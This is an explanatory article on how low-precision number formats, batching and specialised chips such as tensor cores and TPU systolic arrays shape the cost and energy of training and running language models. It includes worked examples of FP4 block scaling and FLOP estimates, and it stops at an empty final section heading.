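# How specialised chips and low-precision arithmetic change the cost and location of AI computation

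## The arithmetic behind an AI model and what makes it costly

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of billions of numbers and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text. Nearly all of that procedure is matrix multiplication, and the numbers in it can be imprecise. Models often lose little quality when each number is stored in 8 bits, or even 4, instead of 16 or 32. Chip designers at Nvidia, Google and elsewhere have built circuits specifically for multiplying low-precision matrices. Model developers have also used lower precision to compress models to fit on laptops and phones. Both developments make AI computation cheaper, and compression also lets some of it move out of data centres. The size of both effects depends on whether a given task is limited by arithmetic or by memory.

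### Weights, activations and the KV cache

A model handles text as tokens, chunks that are usually a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a row of numbers, thousands long in a large model, and passes the row through a stack of layers. The values in the row at each layer are called activations. They depend on the text and last only as long as the computation uses them. The layers multiply the activations by other numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they are the same for every user.

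A toy layer with four weights, handling two tokens of two numbers each, looks like this:

```
[ 1  2 ]     [ 2  5 ]     [ 4  11 ]
[ 3  1 ]  ×  [ 1  3 ]  =  [ 7  18 ]
```

Each row on the left is a token, the middle block holds the weights, and each row on the right is a token's new activations. The 4 comes from 1×2 + 2×1, and the 11 from 1×5 + 2×3. In a real layer, the sums run over thousands of terms, so each weight requires one multiplication and very nearly one addition per token. That is about 2 FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications) per weight per token. Both tokens use the same four weights, so a chip can fetch them from memory once and use them twice, and this reuse explains much of the economics of AI hardware.

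Layers of this kind process each token separately. Another step, attention, combines each token with the ones before it. For each token, the model computes a key, which determines how much the token affects later ones, and a value, which is the information it passes to them. Past keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of reprocessing the whole text for every new token.

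This store can become very large. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates its size for LLaMA 2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. For each token, the model stores a key and a value for each of 40 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) in each of 40 layers. Each key and each value has 128 numbers, stored in 2 bytes each, so the total is 819 kilobytes per token, or 6.7 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens. The model's weights take 26 gigabytes, so the stores for four such texts need more memory than the weights.

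Designers have since reduced the memory needed to store each token's keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 516 kilobytes per token for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B and 70 for DeepSeek-V3, a larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that compresses its keys and values. With *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company reduced this to 890 bytes, partly by letting layers share one cache and partly by storing it at 4 bits per number. That figure excludes a fixed-size store for the most recent tokens. At that rate, a million tokens would take about 0.9 gigabytes, compared with 516 gigabytes for LLaMA-3.1 405B.

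### Counting operations

The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter covers a model in use. Training costs three times as much per token, for a reason that How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives. After the forward calculation come two more matrix multiplications of the same size. One works out how each weight should change, and the other carries the error back to the layer before. Hence the two standard rules of thumb:

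- training: 6 FLOP × parameters × training tokens
- running the model: 2 FLOP × parameters × tokens processed

The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The main training run therefore took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip introduced in 2022, would take about 310 years to do this at its peak 16-bit rate. Producing one token with the finished model takes 98 billion FLOP, which the same chip could do in about a ten-thousandth of a second at that rate.

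The rules are decent approximations. Zhao and colleagues list the training FLOP per token for four models, and 6 FLOP per parameter comes within a fifth of each figure. It gives 2,430 billion for the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA, where they list 2,448 billion, and 222 billion for DeepSeek-V3, where they list 250 billion. The rules leave out attention, which takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. How To Scale Your Model estimates that attention matches the rest of the training arithmetic only at around 64,000 tokens for a model whose rows are 8,000 numbers wide, and at shorter lengths for smaller models.

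### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Running a trained model, called inference, has two stages. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and fills the KV cache. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. By the rule of thumb, a prompt token and an answer token require the same amount of arithmetic, yet AI companies charge more for output. In a 2026 lecture for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*Reiner Pope*), the chip designer Reiner Pope recalled output prices of three to five times the input price and attributed the difference to memory.

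How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* defines arithmetic intensity as the FLOP a computation performs divided by the bytes it moves. The intensity needed to keep a chip's arithmetic circuits busy is the ratio of the chip's arithmetic speed to its memory bandwidth. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so it needs about 295 FLOP per byte. Computations above that ratio are compute-bound, while those below it are limited by memory bandwidth and leave the arithmetic circuits idle part of the time.

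Generating text for one user requires far too little arithmetic per byte fetched to keep the chip busy. A 16-bit weight occupies 2 bytes, and the chip performs 2 FLOP with it before fetching the next, which is 1 FLOP per byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a range of one to two. When the chip processes a 2,000-token prompt, it uses each weight it fetches 2,000 times. Training reuses each weight even more, since a batch of two million tokens spread over 128 chips gives each chip about 16,000 tokens to process.

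The times below are for a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters on one H100 running at its peak rates. They exclude the KV cache.

| One pass through the model | Time for the arithmetic | Time to read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One new token for one user | 0.016 ms | 4.8 ms |
| One new token for each of 300 users | 4.9 ms | 4.8 ms |
| A prompt of 2,000 tokens | 32 ms | 4.8 ms |

Chips can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower task determines the total time. The H100 needs at least 32 milliseconds to process the prompt and at least 9.6 seconds to write an answer of equal length for a single user. Its arithmetic circuits are idle for nearly all of those 9.6 seconds. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) defines the same lower limit for a single user but includes the cache, dividing the total bytes of weights and KV cache by memory bandwidth. When a model is too big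 for one chip, the chips that share it must also exchange results in every layer. The fixed delay of those messages is a critical bottleneck to fast generation, according to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*.

Prefill is usually limited by arithmetic and decode by memory, but the bottleneck can shift. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, models prefill as shifting towards the memory limit when prompts are very short, because each weight is reused too little, or very long, because attention dominates. It models decode as shifting towards the arithmetic limit when a server handles many users at once. The gap between the stages is still typically wide. For the model Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode moves roughly 100 times more bytes per FLOP than prefill.

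Hardware trends have made the memory limit worse. Epoch AI, a research group, found in data up to 2023 that the computing speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory bandwidth doubled only every 4.1 years. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the speed of Nvidia chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their bandwidth rose 17-fold, but their speed figures are for 64-bit arithmetic, which AI models hardly use. They expect the gap to keep growing. Pope calls the ratio of computing speed to bandwidth reasonably stable over Nvidia's last three generations. But according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the H100 needs more FLOP per byte than the A100 before it, so the ratio rose in at least one of those steps.

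### Batches

The middle row of the table contains the remedy that every large provider uses. A server collects requests from many users into a batch and generates the next token for all of them in one pass, so that each reading of the weights serves everyone. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the batch size at which reading and arithmetic take equally long:

best batch size = (bytes per parameter × FLOP per second) ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

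An H100 with 16-bit weights reaches this point at about 295 requests. Until then, an extra user barely lengthens a pass, but beyond it each pass takes longer and the cost per token stops falling. Pope estimates that serving users one by one can cost a thousand times more than serving them in batches. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, the ratio calculated from the H100's figures is closer to 300. Users don't wait long for a batch, because in Pope's description the server starts a new one every 20 milliseconds, whether or not it is full.

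Batching cannot share the KV cache between users, because every user has a different conversation. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates the effect for LLaMA 2-13B on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens of text per user. One user gets about 200 tokens per second. Sixteen users together get 788, although proportional scaling would give them 3,200, and at about that point the chips run out of memory. With a cache one-fifth the size, the same chips could hold 64 conversations and produce 3,757 tokens per second. Shrinking the cache therefore reduces a provider's costs far more than the saving in storage alone would suggest.

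A phone or laptop has one user and usually processes a batch of one, which corresponds to the top row of the table. Its speed depends on how many bytes it must read for each token.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The models described so far are dense, meaning that every token passes through every weight. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing step picks a few of them for each token. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion per token, so the training estimate above used 49 billion. Using the full parameter count would overstate the training compute by a factor of 33. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* activates 8 billion parameters for each prompt token and 16 billion for each generated token, out of 552 billion in its main network. DeepSeek chose that split for AI agents, which process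 far more prompt tokens than they generate.

A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic, but memory still has to hold every expert. Ma and Patterson therefore say the design helps training but makes inference harder. In a large batch, different users' tokens go to different experts, so the chips read nearly all the weights but use each for only a fraction of the users. To keep the arithmetic circuits busy, the batch has to grow in proportion to the ratio of total to active parameters. For a ratio of eight, Pope estimates that this takes about 2,400 simultaneous conversations. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 37 billion active, has a ratio of 18 and would need more than 5,000.

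When a model serves a single user, however, the chip reads only the experts that the current token needs. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token, reaches nearly 20 tokens per second on personal computers with AI chips, while dense models of similar ability generate fewer than 10. The computer still needs enough memory to hold all 236 billion parameters.

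### What fewer bits buy

One benefit of storing numbers in fewer bits is faster arithmetic. A TPU v5e performs about 197 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 394 trillion on 8-bit integers. To get this speedup, the chip must have circuits for the format, and the activations must be in low precision as well as the weights. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that rounding only the weights saves no arithmetic, because the multiplication still runs at the higher precision.

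Lower precision also makes a model smaller. Halving the bits per number halves the memory the model occupies and the bytes a chip must read for each token, whatever circuits the chip has. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model whose expert weights are in a 4-bit format but are multiplied by 8-bit activations. Current chips run that combination no faster than 8-bit by 8-bit, so for now the 4-bit format only reduces how much memory the model takes up and how much data the chip reads.

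Lower precision can speed up arithmetic and reduce the number of bytes a chip has to read, and the bottleneck determines which gain matters. Training and processing long prompts need faster arithmetic, while generating text for a single user needs fewer bytes. Cutting an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to 4 shrinks its weights from 16 gigabytes to 4 and the minimum time per token on an H100 from 4.8 milliseconds to 1.2, even if the arithmetic is no faster. Servers that batch requests can use both gains. With 8-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, the best batch size on a TPU v5e is 120 tokens instead of 240. If the arithmetic also drops to 8 bits, the chip calculates twice as fast, so the best batch size returns to about 240 and the maximum output doubles.

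### Why cost and location matter

Forecasters estimate the world's AI computing power by multiplying the number of chips by operations per second. Operations per second vary with the number format, and a chip that is waiting for memory achieves only a small part of its rated speed. Regulators also count training FLOP and chip performance, and they can monitor a few large data centres more easily than millions of small devices. Batching favours data centres, though it requires only modest scale. Pope's batch of about 2,000 conversations corresponds to about 128,000 tokens per second. Compression favours personal devices, because a smaller model needs less memory and bandwidth, which are what those devices lack most.

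## Number formats from 32 bits down to 4

An 8-bit format has 256 bit patterns, so it can represent at most 256 different numbers, and a 4-bit format can represent at most 16. Integer formats space those numbers evenly, while floating-point formats place them close together near zero and further apart as they grow, like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Quantisation replaces each number in a model with a nearby value that the chosen format can represent.

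### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number has three fields. The sign bit makes it positive or negative, the exponent picks a power of two, and the mantissa picks a point between that power and the next. Engineers write the split as ExMy, for x exponent bits and y mantissa bits. Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, an industry standard for low-precision formats, give the rule:

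value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + mantissa ÷ 2^y)

The bias is a constant that lets the exponent field represent both small and large powers of two. It is 7 in the 8-bit format E4M3. The bit pattern 0 1000 101 has sign 0, exponent 8 and mantissa 5, so its value is 2^(8 − 7) × (1 + 5/8), or 3.25. The nearest other values the format can represent are 3 and 3.5. When the exponent field is zero, the rule drops the leading 1 and fixes the power at 2^(1 − bias), so the values decrease to zero in even steps.

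An extra mantissa bit halves the gaps between neighbouring values, while an extra exponent bit doubles the number of powers of two the format covers. At a fixed width, adding a bit to one means taking a bit from the other. The 8-bit format E4M3 has eight steps between consecutive powers of two and a maximum value of 448. E5M2, also 8 bits wide, has four steps and a maximum of 57,344.

| Format | Bits | Exponent + mantissa | Largest value | Steps per doubling | In Nvidia tensor cores since |
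|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 + 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 8,388,608 | ordinary circuits only |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 + 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1,024 | 2020 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 + 10 | 65,504 | 1,024 | 2017 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 + 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 | 2020 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 + 2 | 57,344 | 4 | 2022 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 + 3 | 448 | 8 | 2022 |
| INT8 | 8 | none | 127 | even spacing | 2018 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 + 1 | 6 | 2 | 2024 |
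| INT4 | 4 | none | 7 | even spacing | 2018 |

Tensor cores are Nvidia's circuits for multiplying small matrices in one instruction. The last column combines Nvidia's lists of supported formats with launch years from *Nvidia GPU Architecture*, an online wiki. Some formats appeared earlier in other circuits. Nvidia's ordinary circuits could do FP16 arithmetic in the Pascal generation of 2016, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Google's TPUs used INT8 and BF16 before tensor cores did.

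BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 mantissa bits cut off. It keeps the full range of FP32, so numbers that fit in FP32 almost never overflow. FP16 has steps eight times finer than BF16 but a much smaller range, so training software often has to multiply gradients (the corrections computed during training) by a constant to keep them within that range. TF32 combines the exponent of FP32 with the mantissa of FP16. Tensor cores use it to multiply numbers stored in memory as FP32, so it speeds up computation without reducing memory use.

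*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposed the two FP8 variants, with E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients. E4M3 uses the codes that would otherwise represent infinity for ordinary numbers, which raises its maximum from 240 to 448. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) recommended E4M3 for gradients as well, in a version of FP8 where the format's own range matters less because each small group of numbers has its own multiplier.

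### Four bits and a shared scale

The standard 4-bit float, E2M1, has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. These are all its magnitudes:

| Exponent bits | Mantissa 0 | Mantissa 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 4 | 6 |

A signed 4-bit floating-point number can take 15 distinct values, because zero appears twice. Hardly any weights or activations fall in this range as they are, so software divides them by a scale before rounding, and the chip multiplies by that scale afterwards. Block scaling gives each short run of numbers its own scale. Two block-scaled 4-bit formats dominate.

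MXFP4 comes from the 2023 standard, which AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm wrote together. Software converts numbers to it as follows:

1. Split the numbers into blocks of 32.
2. Find the largest magnitude in the block, round it down to a power of two and divide by 4, the largest power of two in FP4. The result is the block's scale.
3. Divide every number by the scale and round to the nearest FP4 value. Anything above 6 becomes 6.

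The scale is always a power of two, so the format stores only its exponent, in 8 bits (E8M0). A block takes 8 + 32 × 4 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per number.

NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, uses blocks of 16 and stores each scale in E4M3, which has values between the powers of two. E4M3 covers a much smaller range than E8M0, so NVFP4 adds a second scale, in FP32, for the whole tensor (one matrix of weights or activations). Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives the procedure:

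1. Divide the largest magnitude in the tensor by 6 × 448, the product of the FP4 and E4M3 maxima. This is the tensor scale.
2. For each block, divide its largest magnitude by 6 and by the tensor scale, and round the result to E4M3. This is the stored block scale.
3. Divide each number by both scales and round to FP4.

A block holds sixteen 4-bit numbers and an 8-bit scale, which takes 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per number. The single scale for the whole tensor adds almost nothing. An 8-billion-parameter model stored entirely this way would need 4.5 gigabytes, compared with 4.25 gigabytes in MXFP4.

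Scales add little arithmetic because a tensor core applies them once per pair of blocks. It multiplies the 4-bit numbers of the two blocks pair by pair, adds the products, and then applies both blocks' scales to the sum.

### A worked example

If eight numbers, including an outlier of 12, are rounded to FP4 with a single scale, that scale must be 2 to bring the 12 down to FP4's maximum of 6. If the numbers are instead split into two blocks of four, the first block's largest number is 0.75, so its scale is 0.75 ÷ 6 = 0.125. The second block contains the 12, so its scale is still 2. The MXFP4 and NVFP4 procedures both give exactly these two scales.

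| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.75 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 12 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| One scale | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Two block scales | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

With a scale of 0.125, −0.4 becomes −0.4 ÷ 0.125 = −3.2, which rounds to −3, the nearest FP4 value. Multiplying by the scale again gives −3 × 0.125 = −0.375. With the single scale of 2, −0.4 becomes −0.4 ÷ 2 = −0.2, which rounds to zero. The single scale turns five of the seven ordinary numbers into zero.

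The errors add up to 2.05 with one scale and 1.10 with two. All of the improvement is in the first block, where the total falls from 1.05 to 0.10. The errors of the outlier's neighbours don't change. Block scaling limits the effect of an outlier to its own block, so smaller blocks leave fewer numbers exposed. An outlier affects 31 other numbers in MXFP4 and 15 in NVFP4.

The two formats give different results if 0.9 replaces the 0.75. The ideal scale is then 0.15, which MXFP4 cannot store. It uses 0.125 instead, so the scaled number is 7.2, and cutting that to 6 gives back 0.75. NVFP4 stores a scale of about 0.143 and gives back 0.857. Rounding MXFP4's scale up to 0.25 avoids the cut and gives back 1.0, but it makes the steps coarser for the rest of the block. In *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) propose rounding up only when the scaled maximum reaches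 7. This beat always rounding down in 67% of the setups they tried, but by only 0.12 percentage points of accuracy on average.

NVFP4, which has the finer scale, was more accurate than MXFP4 on all seven models that Cook, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested in *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types*. They rounded weights and activations to the nearest value, with no further tuning. Average accuracy on five standard tests was 73.5% in BF16, 72.4% in NVFP4 and 70.5% in MXFP4. Tuning narrows the gap. Frumkin and colleagues at AMD, which builds MXFP4 into its chips, tried many combinations of correction methods on six models of up to 8 billion parameters. The best NVFP4 version did better on four models and the best MXFP4 version on two.

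### Why models tolerate rounding, and why outliers hurt

These errors are large by the standards of ordinary computing. In *INT v.s. FP*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured them on 10,752 tensors from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. NVFP4 had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 20.6 decibels, which means a typical error is about 9% of the size of a typical number. Yet the score of the largest model Cook and colleagues tested, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, fell only from 81.5% to 80.9%.

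Much of this tolerance comes from rounding errors partly cancelling in matrix multiplication. Each output is a sum of thousands of products, and rounding to the nearest value errs upwards about as often as downwards. If the errors are independent, a sum of 4,096 terms has a typical error only 64 times that of one term, compared with 4,096 times if the errors were all in the same direction. Tensor cores also keep the running sum in FP32, and software usually leaves the most sensitive steps in 16 bits, so coarse rounding affects only the inputs.

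Errors that lean one way do not cancel. Standard 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, and Chen and colleagues found that the one extra negative value biased the gradients and made training worse until they stopped using it. Small models also tolerate less error. The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5's score dropped from 51.1% to 45.2% in NVFP4. Test scores can also make a compressed model look better than it is, since a multiple-choice answer may stay the same even when the probabilities behind it shift considerably.

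Outliers are the main obstacle because the largest number in a group determines the scale, and therefore the rounding error for everything else. Chen and colleagues describe a group by its crest factor, the largest magnitude divided by the root-mean-square (a kind of average size). For whole rows of a matrix, a quarter of the tensors had an average crest factor of about 12 or more, and the worst reached 60. At a crest factor of 12, a number of average size becomes 0.5 after scaling, the smallest FP4 value above zero, and at 60 it rounds to zero. In blocks of 16, the upper quartile was 2.39, which puts an average-sized number at about 2.5, well inside the format's range.

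Activations are less predictable than weights. *MixFP4* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that crest factors were fairly stable in weights but differed greatly between layers in activations. Giving activations more bits helps. Frumkin and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, and it scored 79.6% with both weights and activations at 4 bits, 85.7% with 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations, and 85.4% in BF16. They did not test 6-bit weights with 4-bit activations, so their result cannot show that extra bits help activations more than weights.

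Software can also spread an outlier across a group of numbers before rounding. A Hadamard rotation replaces the numbers in the group with scaled sums and differences of all of them, which turns (12, 0, 0, 0) into (6, 6, 6, 6). A matching rotation of the other matrix in the multiplication cancels the effect, so the product stays the same apart from rounding.

### Integers or floating point

At the same bit width, integers have finer steps than floats near the top of their range, and floats have finer steps near zero. In the worked example, INT4 runs from −7 to 7, so the block with the outlier needs a scale of 12 ÷ 7, or 1.71, and all three small numbers in it round to zero. INT4's errors in that block total 1.2, compared with 1.0 for FP4. In the block without the outlier, INT4 does better, with errors of 0.057 against 0.100.

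Early evidence favoured floats over integers. When Micikevicius and colleagues converted trained 16-bit models to 8 bits, the language model BERT Base scored 88.1 on a question-answering test in FP8 and 76.9 in INT8, compared with 88.2 before conversion. But they used a single scale for each activation tensor, and integers perform worst under that condition. Chen and colleagues compared floats and integers again using block scales, on 12 models of 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. They judged each format by how closely the model's next-token probabilities matched those of the BF16 original. MXINT8 is part of the 2023 standard, and Chen and colleagues devised MXINT4 and NVINT4 as integer counterparts to the 4-bit float formats.

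| Comparison | Winner with plain rounding | Winner after Hadamard rotation |
|---|---|---|
| MXINT8 or MXFP8 | integer, 12 of 12 | integer, 12 of 12 |
| MXINT4 or MXFP4 | float, 12 of 12 | float, 12 of 12 |
| NVINT4 or NVFP4 | float, 12 of 12 | integer, 12 of 12 |

At 8 bits, block scales make most of E4M3's range redundant, while its three mantissa bits still limit its precision. Chen and colleagues' measurements imply a typical error of 2.7% for MXFP8 and 1% for MXINT8. They calculate that integers are more accurate at 8 bits whenever a block's crest factor is below 7.55, and few blocks exceed that. For NVFP4 and NVINT4 the threshold is 2.39, which is well within the range of real data, so a modest change in the numbers can change which format is more accurate. Zou and colleagues derive a slightly lower threshold, 2.224. Rotation favours integers because it brings the numbers in a block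 closer to the maximum, where FP4 can represent only 4 and 6. Cook and colleagues saw the same reversal on three Qwen3.5 models, where NVFP4 led by 0.5 points without rotation and NVINT4 led by 1.5 with it.

Integer circuits are also simpler. Using a hardware model rather than measurements of real chips, Chen and colleagues estimate that integer circuits use 37% less energy than floating-point circuits at 8 bits and 38% less at 4 bits. Integer sums are also exact, because adding products of 8-bit integers in a 32-bit integer involves no rounding (*EmuGEMM*, 2026).

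Two groups propose choosing between floats and integers separately for each block. NVFP4's block scales are always positive, so their sign bit can record the choice without using extra memory. Cook and colleagues' version, IF4, raised average accuracy from NVFP4's 72.4% to 72.8%, closing about a third of the gap to BF16. Zou and colleagues estimate that supporting their version, MixFP4, would enlarge a tensor core by 3.1%.

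Chip makers have so far moved towards floating-point formats. Nvidia's 2018 and 2020 tensor cores supported INT4, but Nvidia's list of supported formats for its 2024 Blackwell chips includes FP4 but not INT4. INT8 is still on the list, but Red Hat's *Supported AI accelerator model quantization formats* warns that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, cannot run INT8 models on Blackwell, and recommends FP8 or NVFP4.

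## How chips are designed for matrix multiplication

An ordinary processor spends little of its energy on arithmetic. In 2014 Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford University, estimated that a processor instruction used about 70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the integer addition inside it used 0.1. Most of the rest went into fetching the instruction, moving numbers in and out of storage and coordinating the steps. AI chips avoid much of this overhead because a matrix multiplication follows the same sequence of steps whatever the numbers are and uses each number many times.

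### One multiplication on three kinds of chip

A CPU, the general-purpose processor in a laptop or server, carries out a matrix multiplication as a long list of instructions. At each step it reads two numbers and a running total from its registers (a small store beside the arithmetic circuits), multiplies the numbers, adds the product to the total and writes the total back. The toy layer with four weights and two tokens takes eight of these multiply-adds, so 24 reads and 8 writes. Caches keep recently used weights on the chip, which reduces reads from main memory, but every use of a weight still needs another read from a register. CPUs can also apply one instruction to many numbers at once, which spreads the instruction's overhead across them but doesn't reduce the number of values read from registers.

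A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of simpler cores that work in much the same way. The tensor cores that Nvidia added in 2017 multiply two small matrices at a time. The first ones handled 4×4 matrices, reading 32 numbers and performing 64 multiply-adds, so each number was used in four products. The circuit adds up the products immediately, without storing them individually in registers. It keeps neither matrix afterwards, so the next instruction has to supply both again. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, describe how each later Nvidia generation dealt with the bottleneck that the previous one had exposed. Hopper added a unit that copies blocks of a matrix between main memory and the chip, and Blackwell added a separate memory for the running totals.

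Google's TPU keeps one of the matrices in place. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe the first version, which Google had used in its data centres since 2015. Its main part is a grid of 256 × 256 cells, each with an 8-bit multiplier and an adder. Engineers call such a grid a systolic array, because data moves through it in regular beats:

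1. The chip loads one weight into each cell, where it stays.
2. Activations enter from the left. Each cell multiplies the arriving activation by its weight and passes the activation on to the right.
3. Each cell adds its product to the sum arriving from above and passes the new sum down.
4. Finished sums leave at the bottom.

The toy layer needs a 2 × 2 grid, with the weights 2 and 5 in the top row and 1 and 3 in the bottom row. The tokens are (1, 2) and (3, 1). Each token's second number enters one step after its first, so that it arrives at the same time as the sum it contributes to.

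| Step | Top left (2) | Top right (5) | Bottom left (1) | Bottom right (3) | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×2 = 2 | | | | |
| 2 | 3×2 = 6 | 1×5 = 5 | 2×1 + 2 = 4 | | 4 |
| 3 | | 3×5 = 15 | 1×1 + 6 = 7 | 2×3 + 5 = 11 | 7, 11 |
| 4 | | | | 1×3 + 15 = 18 | 18 |

The array reads eight numbers and writes four, and larger arrays save more memory accesses. In every clock cycle, the full 256 × 256 grid takes in 256 activations and performs 65,536 multiply-adds. It discards each partial sum once the next cell has it, and the weights once the whole batch has passed through. The first TPU peaked at 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An 18-core Intel CPU from the same period, at least twice the TPU's size, peaked at 2.6 trillion. Control circuits took up only 2% of the TPU.

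Keeping weights in place is efficient only if enough activations use them. The first TPU had a memory bandwidth of 34 gigabytes per second, so loading a new set of 65,536 weights took about 1,350 cycles. The array sat idle while new weights loaded unless about 1,350 rows of activations used each set.

### Why narrow multipliers are small

A multiplier circuit does long multiplication in binary. This is 5 × 3 with three-bit numbers:

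```
        1 0 1
      × 0 1 1
      -------
        1 0 1
      1 0 1
    0 0 0
    ---------
    0 1 1 1 1   = 15
```

Multiplying two three-bit numbers produces nine one-bit products, and the circuit needs nearly as many one-bit adders to sum them. Two six-bit numbers produce 36 products, so area and energy grow roughly with the square of the number of bits. A floating-point multiplier multiplies only the mantissas this way, including the leading 1 that the format doesn't store. It adds the exponents, and an adder grows in proportion to the number of bits, so an extra exponent bit adds much less area and energy than an extra mantissa bit.

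| Format | Digits multiplied | One-bit products |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 4 |

Horowitz's figures for integers closely fit the rule that multiplication energy grows with the square of bit width. Multiplying 32-bit integers took 3.1 picojoules and multiplying 8-bit integers took 0.2, a ratio of 15.5, close to the expected 16. Complete floating-point circuits fit the rule less well because a chip has to shift one float until the exponents match before adding two of them, and the running total usually stays in FP32 however narrow the inputs are. Jouppi and colleagues give a sense of the extra energy involved, reporting that an 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy of an FP16 one, and an 8-bit integer addition a thirteenth.

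On current chips, moving from 8-bit to 4-bit formats raises speed less than the fall in one-bit products would suggest. Nvidia rates its Rubin GPU at 4 quadrillion dense operations per second in BF16, 17.5 quadrillion in FP8 and 35 quadrillion in FP4. Moving from BF16 to FP8 makes the chip 4.4 times faster, in line with the fourfold fall in one-bit products. Moving to FP4 only doubles the speed, probably because adders and wiring make up most of the circuit by then. According to Amazon Web Services' *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, each cell of the Trainium3 chip's 128 × 128 arrays performs four multiplications per cycle in either MXFP8 or MXFP4, so the 4-bit format saves memory and bandwidth but does not speed up multiplication.

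### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

*Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) lists Horowitz's figures for the 45-nanometre process alongside Google's for the more recent 7-nanometre process. These process names refer to different generations of chip manufacturing.

| Operation | Energy at 45 nm | Energy at 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two 32-bit integers | 0.1 pJ | 0.03 pJ |
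| Multiplying two FP32 numbers | 3.7 pJ | 1.31 pJ |
| Reading 64 bits from DDR memory | 1,300 pJ | 1,300 pJ |

Reading from a separate memory chip took as much energy as 350 FP32 multiplications with 45-nanometre manufacturing, and takes as much as 1,000 with 7-nanometre manufacturing. Sending a bit requires charging a wire, and longer wires take more energy. Numbers travel a few thousandths of a millimetre inside a multiplier, but centimetres across a circuit board from a separate memory chip. The ratio has grown because better manufacturing shrinks the multiplier but not the board.

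Reading memory on the processor, known as SRAM, takes much less energy than reading external memory. *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (2021) puts a read from external memory at 200 times the energy of one from an 8-kilobyte SRAM. Larger SRAMs use more energy per read, and Jouppi and colleagues chose a systolic array to reduce reads from their 24-megabyte SRAM, which would otherwise have taken far more power than the arithmetic.

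When a chip generates text for one user, it uses far more energy fetching weights than multiplying by them. Fetching an 8-bit weight from DDR memory takes about 160 picojoules, 800 times Horowitz's figure for multiplying it. Batching spreads that energy over many users, and quantisation reduces it in proportion to the bits removed.

### Specialised memory and single-purpose chips

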